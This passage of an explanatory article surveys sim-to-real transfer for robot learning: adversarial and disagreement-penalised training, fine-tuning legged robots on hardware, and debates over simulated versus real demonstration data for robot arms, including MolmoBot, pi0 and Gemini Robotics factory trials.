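where $a_t$ is the robot's action and $b_t$ is the adversary's force, which has a fixed maximum strength. Training alternates between them, improving one while the other stays fixed. The adversary responds to the robot's state at every step, so it can push just as a foot leaves the ground. A randomly drawn friction value, by contrast, stays the same whatever the robot does.

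In simulated walking, hopping and balancing tasks, policies trained against an adversary performed better than ordinary ones when researchers changed masses or friction for the test, but the experiments did not include a real robot. A stronger adversary does not always produce a better policy. OpenAI found that random networks worked better than a trained adversary.

Adversaries are also useful for testing a finished policy. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to attack learned walking controllers that had seemed robust to noise and pushes. The attacks altered sensor readings, changed the commands to the robot or applied outside forces, all within small limits. Some sequences of attacks made the quadrupeds fall. The researchers also confirmed weaknesses on a real robot, which matters because an attack found in simulation might exploit a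 fault in the simulator. Further training against the attacks made the controller more robust.

These falls are compatible with the good field results of walking robots. A field trial estimates how often a robot fails in the conditions it happens to meet, while an attack is a search for any failure within a set limit. A robot can therefore be reliable in the field and still have many weaknesses that an attack would find. Field trials also leave considerable uncertainty about rare failures. ANYmal's controller completed four underground missions without a fall, but a robot that falls three times in four missions on average would still have a 5% chance of doing the same.

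Whether such weaknesses matter depends on where the robot works. Someone who can tamper with its sensors or commands can choose a harmful sequence. Ordinary surroundings can sometimes produce a harmful sequence too, because natural disturbances are not always independent. Stairs or evenly spaced bumps, for example, push a robot in a regular rhythm. Randomized training with independent pushes seldom includes such patterns, so an engineer who expects them has to add them to the training.

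### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

As and colleagues address their counterexample by building a safety margin into training. They prove that the real-world cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the simulator's error in the states the policy visits. In the example above, this term is exactly 0.09, the amount by which $a_1$ exceeded the limit.

Engineers can't calculate the simulator's error without data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement. At each step, the program copies the current situation into several simulators with different parameters, applies the same action in each, and compares the next states. It then trains the policy with the cost

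$$\tilde{c}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

where $v$ is the variance of the predicted next states, added up over all the quantities that describe the state, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy should be. In one simulated run of a quadruped, the variance jumped when the robot stumbled or flipped. Penalizing it makes the policy avoid movements whose outcome depends heavily on unknown parameters.

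SPiDR's policies stayed within their limits on both the race car and the Go1. On the car, they also earned more reward than policies trained with ordinary randomization, which drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR's policies completed every trial without a fall. A competing method designed for robust safety, run with its default settings, followed commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. In three simulated tasks, comparing eight simulators was enough to keep the policies within their limits and added little training time.

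The safety proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the real error. This is plausible when the error lies in a parameter that the simulators vary. But if all the simulators leave out the same delay, their predictions can agree closely and still be wrong.

### Checking for unfamiliar conditions before deployment

Recordings from the real robot can reveal some shared errors. Danesh and colleagues use them to decide whether a policy is ready to run. They train several critics, networks that predict how much reward will follow an action in a given situation. Training makes the critics accurate on data from the current randomization range and pushes their predictions apart on data from just outside it. If the predictions differ widely on recordings from the real robot, the method treats the robot as unfamiliar, widens the range and continues training.

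The researchers tried this on an ANYmal robot, using ten recordings made with an existing safe controller. The critics' disagreement was above the threshold when the simulated body's mass varied by up to 1 kilogram in either direction. It fell below the threshold at up to 3 kilograms, so the researchers did not widen the range to the simulator's default of 5. The policy then completed every 60-second run on concrete, carpet and coated stone, including runs with a 3-kilogram payload.

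The approved policy worked on the robot, but the researchers never ran the rejected one there, so the result does not show that it would have failed. In simulated tests, however, greater disagreement was associated with lower scores. The method adjusts one parameter at a time and needs a controller that can already operate the robot safely. Its recordings must also represent the conditions the robot will face, so ten runs on a bare trail in April would not have revealed the effect of the leaves.

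### Avoiding regions where the simulator is wrong

When engineers know where a simulator fails, they can train the policy to avoid those conditions. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) did this in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses a magnetic field to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. Their policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils in a tokamak in Lausanne 10,000 times a second to keep the plasma in a chosen position and shape.

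The researchers randomized plasma properties that they could not know exactly in advance. They used rewards and rules for ending an episode early to steer the policy away from conditions that the simulator represented poorly. The policy then ran on the real tokamak without further training. This approach suits a plasma controller, which can often reach its target by a route that the simulator models well, but it is less suited to a trail-riding robot, which has less choice about the ground in front of it.

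The bicycle team used a similar idea on an indoor course, where the robot jumped from a ramp onto a staircase. In simulation, the robot could approach slowly, hit the front edge of the stairs with its rear wheel and carry on. On the real robot, such impacts burst tyres and broke rims and carbon frames. The researchers spent several months adjusting the course and the randomization until the policy avoided this and other dangerous landings. The policy then completed eight of ten real runs and 99% of simulated runs.

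## Quadrupeds that keep learning on hardware

Training can also continue on the real robot, where failures on unfamiliar ground become training data. In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) trained policies in simulation for the Unitree A1, the small quadruped from the RMA experiments, and then fine-tuned them on a lawn and three indoor surfaces. The simulation-trained policies stumbled or fell on all four surfaces, but after at most two and a half hours of training on each, the robot moved steadily.

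### Measuring reward and getting up without a simulator

The policies learned to imitate reference motions. One came from motion capture of a dog pacing, a gait in which both legs on one side swing together. The other was a sidestep drawn by an artist. The largest term in the reward, with half of the total weight, compared the robot's joint angles $q_j$ with the reference angles $\hat{q}_j$:

$$\exp\Big(-5\sum_j (\hat{q}_j - q_j)^2\Big)$$

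If all 12 joints are off by 0.1 radians, this term is 0.55 instead of 1. The robot's joint sensors measure these angles directly. Other terms need the body's position and velocity, which a simulator knows exactly but the A1 can't measure. Smith and colleagues estimated them with a Kalman filter, which added up accelerations from the motion sensor and corrected the result whenever a foot touched the ground. The filter treated that foot as stationary, so the motion of the leg's joints gave the body's velocity. The estimated position drifted over several episodes but was accurate enough within one.

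A separate policy got the robot back on its feet after a fall. The researchers trained it in simulation by dropping the robot from about half a metre at random angles. They rewarded the policy at first only for rolling the robot upright, and then also for matching a standing pose once upright. The policy succeeded after every fall in the real experiments without fine-tuning. The manufacturer's recovery routine was slower and less reliable on memory foam.

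On the lawn, the robot learned to pace forward and backward in the same session. On each attempt, it used the direction that led back toward its starting point, so people had to carry it back less often.

Because real data is scarce, the algorithm learns from each recorded step many times. This can make a Q-function overestimate some actions, which the policy then chooses. Smith and colleagues used REDQ, which trains ten Q-functions and uses the lower estimate from two picked at random. They also discarded the simulated data before fine-tuning and started with 5,000 real steps, about two and a half minutes, collected with the pretrained policy.

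Before fine-tuning, the robot made little progress pacing forward on the lawn and tended to trip when pacing backward. In less than two hours, it learned to do both with very few falls. Indoors, the robot twitched violently and fell when using its pretrained sidestep on carpet, a doormat with crevices and memory foam. Fine-tuning on each of these surfaces took less than two and a half hours, including battery changes and malfunctions. Ten test trials before and after fine-tuning showed improvement in every case, with the largest gains on the lawn and the foam.

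### Comparison with policies that stay fixed

The zero-shot policy in these trials is a fairly weak baseline for fine-tuning because its pretraining covered only flat ground. With RMA, whose weights stay fixed, the same type of robot had crossed a mattress in every trial, though it used an ordinary walk, which is more stable than a sidestep.

Smith and colleagues compared fine-tuning against RMA only in simulation. They trained every method on flat ground with randomized physics, then tested it on flat, rugged and very slippery ground. RMA did well on flat ground but much worse on the other two, and more data did not help. A second method, which searched for the best encoding in each new environment, improved somewhat but could only choose among behaviours it had already learned. Fine-tuning also failed at first on the difficult ground, then recovered. The researchers chose conditions outside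 the training range, so the comparison applies to cases engineers did not foresee.

### Learning to walk from scratch in 20 minutes

A year later, the same group trained a walking policy without any simulation. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) started an A1 with an untrained network on each of five surfaces, which were foam tiles, a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. On each surface, the robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes, using about 20,000 control steps, or 17 minutes of data. On the foam tiles, it was inching forward after five minutes and taking large, unbalanced steps after ten. After fifteen, it moved more cautiously and stayed upright.

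The algorithm was a version of an existing one. A laptop updated the critic, the network that estimates future reward, 20 times between actions, which were a twentieth of a second apart. Normalizing values inside the critic helped it learn from so many updates. Each joint could move only 0.2 or 0.4 radians from a default position, and without these limits a simulated A1 made no progress.

Training on hardware prevents a policy from exploiting a simulator's errors, but the policy can still exploit a badly designed reward. The first reward measured forward speed in the robot's own frame of reference, in which falling head first counts as moving forward fast, so the A1 learned to dive. The researchers fixed this by counting only motion parallel to the ground.

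"From scratch" applies only to the walking policy. The get-up policy came from the 2021 project and was trained in simulation, which the researchers also used to choose their settings. RMA's training took 1.2 billion simulated steps, 60,000 times as many as the A1 took here, but it produced one policy for many surfaces and loads, whereas each 20-minute run produced a policy trained to walk forward on one surface.

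### Why learning on hardware is risky

Reinforcement learning has to try actions with unknown results. It usually does this by adding randomness to the policy's commands, which can cause abrupt changes between commands that can strain gears or throw a robot off balance. A falling robot or swinging arm can also hit the person there to reset it.

*STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) shows how many falls to expect from a humanoid learning to walk. In simulation, its two robots learned from 13 minutes of data but fell about 440 times, roughly once every two seconds. Stiffer joints and mirrored copies of the recorded steps had already cut the number of falls from more than 2,000. On a real humanoid, each fall would require a reset and wear down the hardware. Almost all the falls happened before the robot could walk, so faster learning also reduces damage.

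Heat, wear and battery drain also change the robot during practice, while the algorithm keeps learning from older recordings. A jump that worked with a full battery may be impossible an hour later, but the algorithm still trains on the old recording as a success.

A pretrained policy can get worse before it improves, because its critic learned to predict rewards in the simulator. Suppose a long stride is worth 10 in simulation and a short one 8, but on wet grass the long stride slips and is worth 4. Until the critic learns this, each update pushes the policy toward longer strides. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, tested an extreme case by moving a quadruped's policy to a different simulator and keeping the old critic fixed. The policy did not reach a good gait, and the critic's final loss was 0.2, compared with 0.007 when it kept learning.

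Policies trained in the real world can also overfit to the peculiarities of one machine in one room. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 56-centimetre humanoid called ToddlerBot on a treadmill while a robot arm supported it with elastic ropes. When the arm stayed high throughout training, the reward rose quickly, but it collapsed in a test with the arm 2 centimetres lower. The policy had learned to rely on the support, much as Jakobi's controllers had relied on noise that was present in every trial.

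### Limiting what the robot can try

Hu and colleagues reduced this dependence by lowering the arm gradually during training. Their policy, like RMA's, received an encoding of the robot's physics. On the real robot, they adjusted only this encoding and trained a new critic. Twenty minutes of this training doubled the walking speed. When they instead fine-tuned the whole policy, its performance improved at first and then quickly collapsed.

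Daneshmand and colleagues restricted the changes to the network's weights. They kept each layer's original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trained only a correction, the product of a column $B$ and a row $A$:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, this correction has 512 adjustable numbers, compared with 65,536 weights in the layer itself. A safety filter monitored the robot's tilt and switched to a recovery policy when a fall seemed likely. In a test with a deliberately fragile trotting policy, ordinary fine-tuning caused about 14 failures, such as falls and collisions, per run. Adding the recovery policy reduced this to 7.5, and then adding the restricted updates reduced it to zero.

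An hour of restricted fine-tuning on a real Unitree Go2 learning to jump raised the reward from −19 to −7, while ordinary fine-tuning with the same safety filter stalled near −15. People had to define which states counted as safe, because limits learned in simulation often did not match the real robot.

A constrained objective puts the safety limit into the training itself. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward and $C(\pi)$ the expected cost, such as the number of falls, the algorithm keeps the cost below a limit $d$ by solving

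$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. On hardware, the robot may have to fall some number of times before the algorithm can predict falls. Learning the cost in simulation avoids those falls, but Daneshmand and colleagues warn that the reality gap affects such predictions too.

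### Training inside a model of the real robot

Another option is to train inside a model fitted to recordings of the real robot. *Beyond Domain Randomization*, from November 2026, used this method for the tests described earlier with a 15-kilogram payload and oiled plastic. The robot, TRON 1, is a 19-kilogram biped with pointed feet. Its original training had included payloads of up to 3 kilograms and friction coefficients down to 0.4.

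The method has four steps:

1. Train a policy in a randomized simulator. At the same time, train a dynamics model, a network that predicts the robot's next state from its last 16 states and actions.
2. Run 20 different policies on the real robot for a total of about 30 minutes per condition.
3. Continue training the dynamics model on these recordings.
4. Fine-tune the policy inside the model, with no further use of the robot.

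The 20 policies included unfinished ones from earlier in training, because a model fitted to a single policy's data can be badly wrong about others. In one test, such a model predicted steady walking for a policy that collapsed immediately in the simulator. In another simulated test, with the amount of data fixed, the fine-tuned policy scored 0.15 when the data came from one policy, 0.42 when it came from 50 and 0.90 when it came from 320.

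Two safeguards kept the policy from exploiting the model's errors. The model made several predictions of each next state, and training subtracted their disagreement from the reward, much as SPiDR penalizes disagreement between simulators. Each imagined run also lasted only two seconds, so errors had little time to build up. On a slippery simulated floor, the resulting policy succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 78% without the penalty, 60% with a penalty ten times as strong, and 13% with 20-second imagined runs.

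The researchers compared five methods in a second simulator, which stood in for the real robot.

| Method | Success, 15 kg payload | Success, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| RMA with wide randomization | 70% | 95% |
| System identification | 96% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning in the learned model | 97% | 99% |

The wide range included both conditions, but the policy learned to walk on its knees, which the researchers counted as failure. System identification handled the payload well, but on the slippery floor it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. Fine-tuning in the learned model was only slightly better than the best alternative in each condition, but it was the only method that did very well in both.

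The fine-tuned policies succeeded on the real robot, but the researchers ran only five trials per condition. That is too few to establish high reliability, since a policy that works half the time would pass all five about 3% of the time. The researchers did not test RMA or system identification on the real robot. Recording the data was also somewhat risky, because the 20 policies had to run in conditions where the original policy kept failing.

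A dynamics model can also learn while the robot practises. Gao and colleagues describe how a quadruped using the DayDreamer method learned to get up and walk in an hour without anyone resetting it. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), the robot then adapted to new disturbances within ten minutes. For robot arms, *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trains policies inside a video model. A training run takes 25 to 35 hours of computation but avoids manual resets and constant supervision.

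### Human help for robot arms

People can often prevent a robot arm's failures by taking over through remote control. In *BEE* (2026), an operator steps in when the arm is about to fail in a way it cannot recover from, mostly during delicate contact. Each of its three main real-world tasks used 90 attempts. In *ALOE* (2026), the operator intervenes when, for example, the arm is about to drop or damage a phone. The operator intervenes often at first, then less as the policy improves. The corrections also serve as training data, although people make mistakes. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) presents a method for learning from imperfect corrections and reports that online methods still need at least an hour of training for a workable result.

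Some of the strongest results come from the company Physical Intelligence. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, kept a large pretrained model fixed and trained a small network to adjust the movements it proposed. If $\tilde{a}$ is the proposed movement and $a$ the adjusted one, the small network minimizes

$$-Q(x,a)+\beta\,\|a-\tilde{a}\|^2$$

where $x$ describes the situation and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the proposal. Removing this penalty hurt performance more than any other change they tested. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure and could take over when necessary.

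The method used between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data per task. Success at driving a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. Half of the robot's network cable insertions were faster than every demonstration by expert human operators. Total working time was much longer than the duration of the robot data, since five minutes of data on the cable task took about 40 minutes to collect. The pretrained model had also needed 1 to 10 hours of human demonstrations for each task.

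RECAP, another method from the company, instead trains the whole model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the number of completions in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people oversaw twelve robots at once. One corrected the robots remotely, while the other watched for problems and reset objects. The policies reached 80% to 95% success on four tasks and worked 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as before.

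### Humanoids

Real-world reinforcement learning is less advanced for humanoids. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* credits a method called ResFiT with the first success on a humanoid with dexterous hands, which learned to pass an object from one hand to the other. For whole-body movement, the strongest evidence comes from ToddlerBot, which weighs only 3.4 kilograms. It learned to walk faster, and in 15 minutes of real practice it learned from scratch to swing from ropes, which are hard to simulate. A supporting robot arm measured the force of the swing to calculate the reward, and sometimes moved in time with ToddlerBot to help it. Because the arm can lift only 5 kilograms, Hu and colleagues suggest an industrial arm or a bridge crane for full-size humanoids.

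## General-purpose robot arms: simulated data or real data

The pretrained vision-language-action models that Physical Intelligence improves on hardware are general-purpose policies, meant to carry out many tasks. They usually learn by imitation. People steer a robot by remote control, and training adjusts the network to predict their recorded actions. Such a policy needs demonstrations with far more objects and rooms than one robot can encounter. Developers disagree about whether to record these demonstrations mainly on real robots or generate them in simulators.

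Recording real demonstrations is slow. Google needed 17 months to collect 130,000 of them for RT-1, an early model, according to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The table compares several larger or more varied datasets, using figures from *MolmoB0T* (2026), Ai2's paper on a policy trained only in simulation.

| Dataset | Source | Demonstrations | Hours | Environments | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
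| DROID | real | 76,000 | 350 | 564 | 86 |
| Open X-Embodiment | real | 1.4 million | about 2,000 | 311 | 527 |
| AgiBot World | real | over 1 million | 2,976 | over 100 | 217 |
| InternData-A1 | simulated | 630,000 | 7,433 | 227 | 70 |
| MolmoBot-Data | simulated | 1.7 million | 5,704 | 94,200 | 8 |

The simulated datasets contain more hours, and Ai2's has far more environments, but it covers only eight tasks.

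### Levine's argument for real data

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, has worked with both kinds of data, on Google's grasping robots and on the drone trained with random textures. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, he argues that simulation, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers can supplement real robot data but not replace it. Engineers have to decide how each substitute corresponds to the robot, and those decisions limit what the policy can learn.

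Levine also expects the problem to grow as models improve, because more capable networks are better at distinguishing substitute data from real data. If simulated cups look slightly too smooth, for example, a strong network can learn one way to grasp them and another way to grasp real cups, so practice on the simulated cups does little to improve its grasp of real ones. Engineers can hide the difference from the network, but he thinks this also removes information it needs to generalize.

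On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, the host asked why robots can't learn in simulators as pilots do. Levine replied that pilots use the simulator with the goal of flying a real aircraft. He said a network trained on several kinds of data has no such goal and learns to do well on each kind, like someone playing a flying game. He thinks real data has to come first, and that a model with good knowledge of the world can then make use of simulation. Physical Intelligence's models π0 and π0.5 learned from more than 10,000 hours of real-robot data.

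### The argument for simulation

Ai2's researchers think the main obstacle is a shortage of large, varied and open simulators, rather than a reality gap that nobody can close. Producing more simulated data takes more computing power rather than more human labour. One graphics card produced about 53 minutes of successful demonstrations per hour, while they estimate that a human operator records about 20 minutes per hour after resets and mistakes. They put the cost at $2 to $5 per hour of robot data, or roughly $11,000 to $29,000 for the whole dataset.

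Other groups share this confidence to different degrees. Researchers at NVIDIA, which makes graphics cards and robot simulators, have studied mixtures of simulated and real data. Deepak Pathak co-supervised a 2026 project at Carnegie Mellon that trained a mobile arm and hand entirely in simulation. He also co-founded the robotics company Skild AI and worked on RMA and LocoFormer.

### Goldberg's data gap

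Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, doubts that either simulated or real data will be enough soon. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot demonstrations reported at the time amounted to about one year of data, and at that rate of collection, closing the gap would take 100,000 years.

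This calculation assumes that robots need as much data as language models and that collection never speeds up. If the amount recorded doubled every year, starting from one year's worth, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in the 17th year. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how little data existed in 2025 than of how long the gap will last.

Goldberg proposes making robots useful now by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as motion planning and filters that engineers can test one at a time. These robots then collect data as they work. At Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, package-sorting machines gathered 22 years of data in four years. That is more than five times the collection rate in his estimate, though the data covers a narrow kind of work. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help.

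He accepts that learned models will eventually overtake such engineering, so he and Levine disagree partly about timing. Levine also stresses improvement through deployment, for example in a 2026 episode of the podcast Automated.

### Adding simulated demonstrations to real ones

Engineers can combine simulated and real data. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much simulated demonstrations add to a small number of real ones. The team, from UT Austin, NVIDIA and Berkeley, included Goldberg.

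The experiments used a Franka Panda arm in a kitchen and a Fourier GR-1 humanoid at a table. The arm moved objects from the counter to the sink or a cabinet, and closed a cabinet door. The humanoid moved a cup, put a milk carton on a shelf, and poured a ball from a cup into a bowl. People recorded 50 real demonstrations for each kitchen task and 20 for each humanoid task.

The researchers then added two kinds of simulated data. The first came from "digital cousins" of the tasks, which had the same robot, goal and types of object but were not meant to be exact copies. These supplied 10,000 demonstrations per kitchen task and 1,000 per humanoid task. The second was general data, created without regard to the six target tasks. It consisted of 60,000 demonstrations of 20 kitchen tasks and 10,000 of ten tabletop tasks.

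MimicGen, a program that also has a version for two-armed robots, generated these large datasets from a few human demonstrations. It cuts each demonstration into segments, such as reaching for a cup, and ties each segment to an object. When an object is in a new position, the program shifts and rotates the segment to fit, then joins the segments into a new movement.

| Training data | To sink | To cabinet | Close door | Move cup | Shelve milk | Pour | Average |
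|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 44% | 38% | 10% | 65% | 50% | 65% | 45.3% |
| Real and digital cousins | 67% | 72% | 100% | 95% | 70% | 85% | 81.5% |
| Real and general simulation | 58% | 53% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 73.5% |
| All three | 72% | 72% | 100% | 85% | 80% | 90% | 83.2% |

These averages come from the six task results. The paper's own averages for the middle two rows are slightly different, at 81.1% and 76.8%.

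Simulated data raised success on every task. The average gain was 38 percentage points, but it falls to 27 without the cabinet door task. Doubling the real demonstrations for the door to 100 raised the success rate of the policy trained only on real data from 10% to 80%. Each result comes from 10 to 36 trials and is the best of three versions saved during training, so small differences between rows mean little.

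The simulated data also took human work. For each kitchen task, people recorded 100 demonstrations in the simulator, twice as many as on the real arm. On a seventh task, adding simulated data helped more than doubling the real data. The humanoid had to pick up a Rubik's Cube with one hand, put it down, and move it to a basket with the other. It succeeded 15% of the time with 50 real demonstrations, 30% with 100, and 50% with 50 real and 1,000 simulated ones.

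Simulated data helped most where the real demonstrations had gaps. Maddukuri and colleagues left the middle of the work area out of the real data but included it in the simulated data. With the cup placed there, adding simulated data raised the humanoid's success rate from 43% to 100%, but the arm's rose only from 11% to 28% on the sink task. With unfamiliar objects, the humanoid's rate rose from 10% to 80% and the arm's from 33% to 50%.

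The advantage also persisted with more real data. A policy trained on 200 real demonstrations of four tasks succeeded 31% of the time with new objects, and adding both kinds of simulated data raised this to 76%. Policies trained with digital cousins still did better with 400 real demonstrations.

### The mixing ratio

Co-training minimizes a weighted sum of the prediction errors on the two datasets:

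$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

Each term is the average of $-\ln \pi(a\mid o)$ over one dataset, where $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action $a$ after observation $o$. In practice, $\alpha$ is the probability of drawing a training example from simulation. *HyperSim* (2026) uses the same formula and describes $\alpha=1$ as corresponding to zero-shot transfer.

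On the cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, a ratio of 0.99 worked best, with 95% success. An even split did worse, and raising the ratio to 0.995 and 0.999 brought success down to as little as 60%. If all demonstrations are equally long, training uses each real one

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)/20}{\alpha/1000}=\frac{50\,(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

times as often as each simulated one. At 0.5 this is 50 times as often, which may lead the network to memorize the twenty recordings. At 0.99 it is about half as often, and at 0.999 a twentieth, which may be too rare to correct for the simulator's errors.

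Maddukuri and colleagues used a ratio of 0.9 in the kitchen, so training drew on each real demonstration about 22 times as often as each simulated one. They advise tuning the ratio for each project.

The simulated camera had to be roughly in the right place. With the simulator's default view, which was off by more than 35 centimetres, success fell from 95% to 70% on the cup task and from 67% to 56% on the sink task. Adjusting the simulated physics to match the real robot made no difference on the cup task. The simulated movements also had to suit the task. The general data for the humanoid showed only one-armed movements. When the researchers added only this data to the real demonstrations of the two-handed task, at a ratio of 0.99, the robot used one arm and almost never succeeded.

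### MolmoBot against policies trained on real robots

All the robot data used to train MolmoBot, Ai2's policy, is simulated. The demonstrations come from planning programs with access to the exact position of everything in the simulated room. The simulator varies lighting, textures, friction, objects and camera positions, and disturbs the arm's movements so that the data includes recoveries. The data also includes failed grasps if a later try succeeds. The network builds on a pretrained vision-language model with four billion parameters, so it has also learned from real photographs.

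The researchers compared MolmoBot with π0 and π0.5, both fine-tuned on the DROID dataset for the same type of arm. Each policy made 120 real-world attempts to put an object into or onto something, 30 in each of four rooms. They also trained a network with π0's design on MolmoBot's simulated data.

| Policy | Robot data | Workroom | Kitchen | Bedroom | Office | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | simulated | 90% | 70% | 87% | 70% | 79% |
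| π0's design | simulated | 60% | 53% | 23% | 50% | 47% |
| π0.5 | real | 27% | 63% | 10% | 57% | 39% |
| π0 | real | 3% | 20% | 0% | 13% | 9% |

The fairest comparison is between the two networks with π0's design, because they differ mainly in their training data. The one trained on simulated data had five times as many successes. It also scored higher than π0.5, but that difference could be due to chance.

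MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 varies greatly by room. It succeeded in 70% of attempts in the kitchen and office combined, compared with 60% for π0.5, and in 88% in the workroom and bedroom, compared with 18%. The test also suited MolmoBot, since most of its training data shows picking up and placing objects, whereas π0 and π0.5 learned a much wider range of skills. The results contradict the view that some real-robot data is always necessary, because they show that simulation can be enough for a common task with rigid objects. They don't show whether simulation would also do better than real data on other tasks, such as folding laundry.

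Testing in simulation exaggerates the difference between π0.5 and MolmoBot, which averaged 10% and 64%, respectively, across seven simulated tasks. A policy trained on real images also faces a reality gap when it moves to simulated ones, so simulated benchmarks are a poor way to decide whether real or simulated training data is better.

These results bear only indirectly on Levine's prediction that substitutes will help stronger models less. MolmoBot's developers froze the network's image-processing part during training, partly to keep it from adapting to quirks of the simulator. This resembles the restrictions Levine warns about, yet the policy worked well. In the kitchen, a much smaller policy trained on simulated data reached only 37%, but it also had a different design. A proper test would train networks of several sizes on the same simulated and real data.

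Opening doors went less well. A version of MolmoBot on a mobile two-armed robot grasped the handle in four of nine real attempts and opened the door in two, with several hardware faults during the tests. *MolmoB0T* acknowledges that reliable deployment may need real data, including the robot's own failures. Ai2 also collects real data, and its later model MolmoAct 2 came with over 700 hours of two-armed demonstrations, according to The AI Economy's *Ai2's MolmoAct 2 Steps Out of the Lab and Into the World*.

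### Why walking transferred first

Walking robots moved from simulation to hardware years before general-purpose arms. A walking robot touches its surroundings mostly with its feet, and engineers can measure its body in advance. If a foot's contact is slightly off, the next step can usually correct the error. An arm has to handle objects of unknown weight, friction and stiffness. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a gripper drop a glass of water.

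General-purpose arms also take more work to simulate because they handle many kinds of objects. A simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, can practise walking in many places with only some generated terrain, but an arm learning to tidy kitchens needs simulated cups, drawers and cloths, each with a plausible shape and physics. Rewards for arms are harder to write too. The same formula for matching a commanded speed works on grass and stairs, but a reward for grasping a bottle on an open table may fail when the bottle is at the back of a shelf.

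MolmoBot and the co-training study avoid rewards by training robots to imitate demonstrations. Planning programs don't need rewards either, but they must find a workable plan. The programs for Ai2's mobile robot succeeded in only about 25% of attempts to open drawers and cabinets, while those for the fixed arm succeeded in 80% of attempts to pick up objects.

The Carnegie Mellon project, *COWBOY* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), simplifies the reinforcement learning by limiting it to the grasp. A conventional controller first brings the hand close to an object without hitting anything. Three separate policies then learn, in a small simulated box around the object, to grasp from above, from the side, and from the side under a low ceiling, as on a shelf. The researchers place these boxes inside thousands of simulated rooms and train one vision-based policy to imitate the whole sequence. This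 policy transferred zero-shot to hundreds of real objects on tables, on shelves and in drawers. Like Goldberg's proposal, *COWBOY* combines learning with conventional engineering, but it uses the engineering to help produce simulated data.

### Video models as a third kind of simulator

A video model, like the one in RoboWorld, needs no hand-built scenes or equations, so it can learn from recordings how a towel folds even if nobody can write down the physics. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Levine called a good learned model probably the most powerful source of synthetic experience. He added that such experience lets a robot rehearse and compare possible actions, but that new information about the world has to come from real data.

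A video model can produce a convincing image of the wrong outcome. As described earlier, some publicly released models predicted success for robot runs that had failed. Maddukuri and colleagues found a different error when they used a video model to make simulated demonstrations look realistic. When the model changed the images strongly, objects moved, so the recorded actions no longer fitted the scene. For example, if a cup shifts three centimetres in the images while the recorded action stays the same, a robot trained on that demonstration learns to miss the cup.

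The researchers therefore limited the changes. The more realistic images raised success from 48% to 70% with 20 real and 20 simulated cup demonstrations, but made no difference with 1,000 simulated demonstrations. This experiment tested only appearance, because the motion still came from the simulator.

### Robots in factories

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model for robots (Parada, 2026). *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (Song, 2026) describes its trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. A second Gemini model kept track of the task while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

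The robot succeeded 96% of the time. The companies call the trial a proof of concept and have not disclosed its length, the number of attempts or the working speed, so it is unclear from this figure whether the robot could keep up with a production line.

Success rates on less repetitive work have been lower. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google DeepMind's results for the previous model, released in July 2026. An Apollo robot with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in, which also requires lining up the threads, in only 36%. It closed a ziplock bag in 40%.

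Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, credits a few weeks of additional training for much of the improvement at Mercedes-Benz, and says performance dropped only slightly on the real production line. Song does not say how much of the training data was simulated and how much was real, so the 96% supports neither side of the dispute. Ai2 has released MolmoBot's models, data and code, so other laboratories can repeat the comparison with π0.5 on their own tasks.

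## A shop run by a language model, in simulation and in an office

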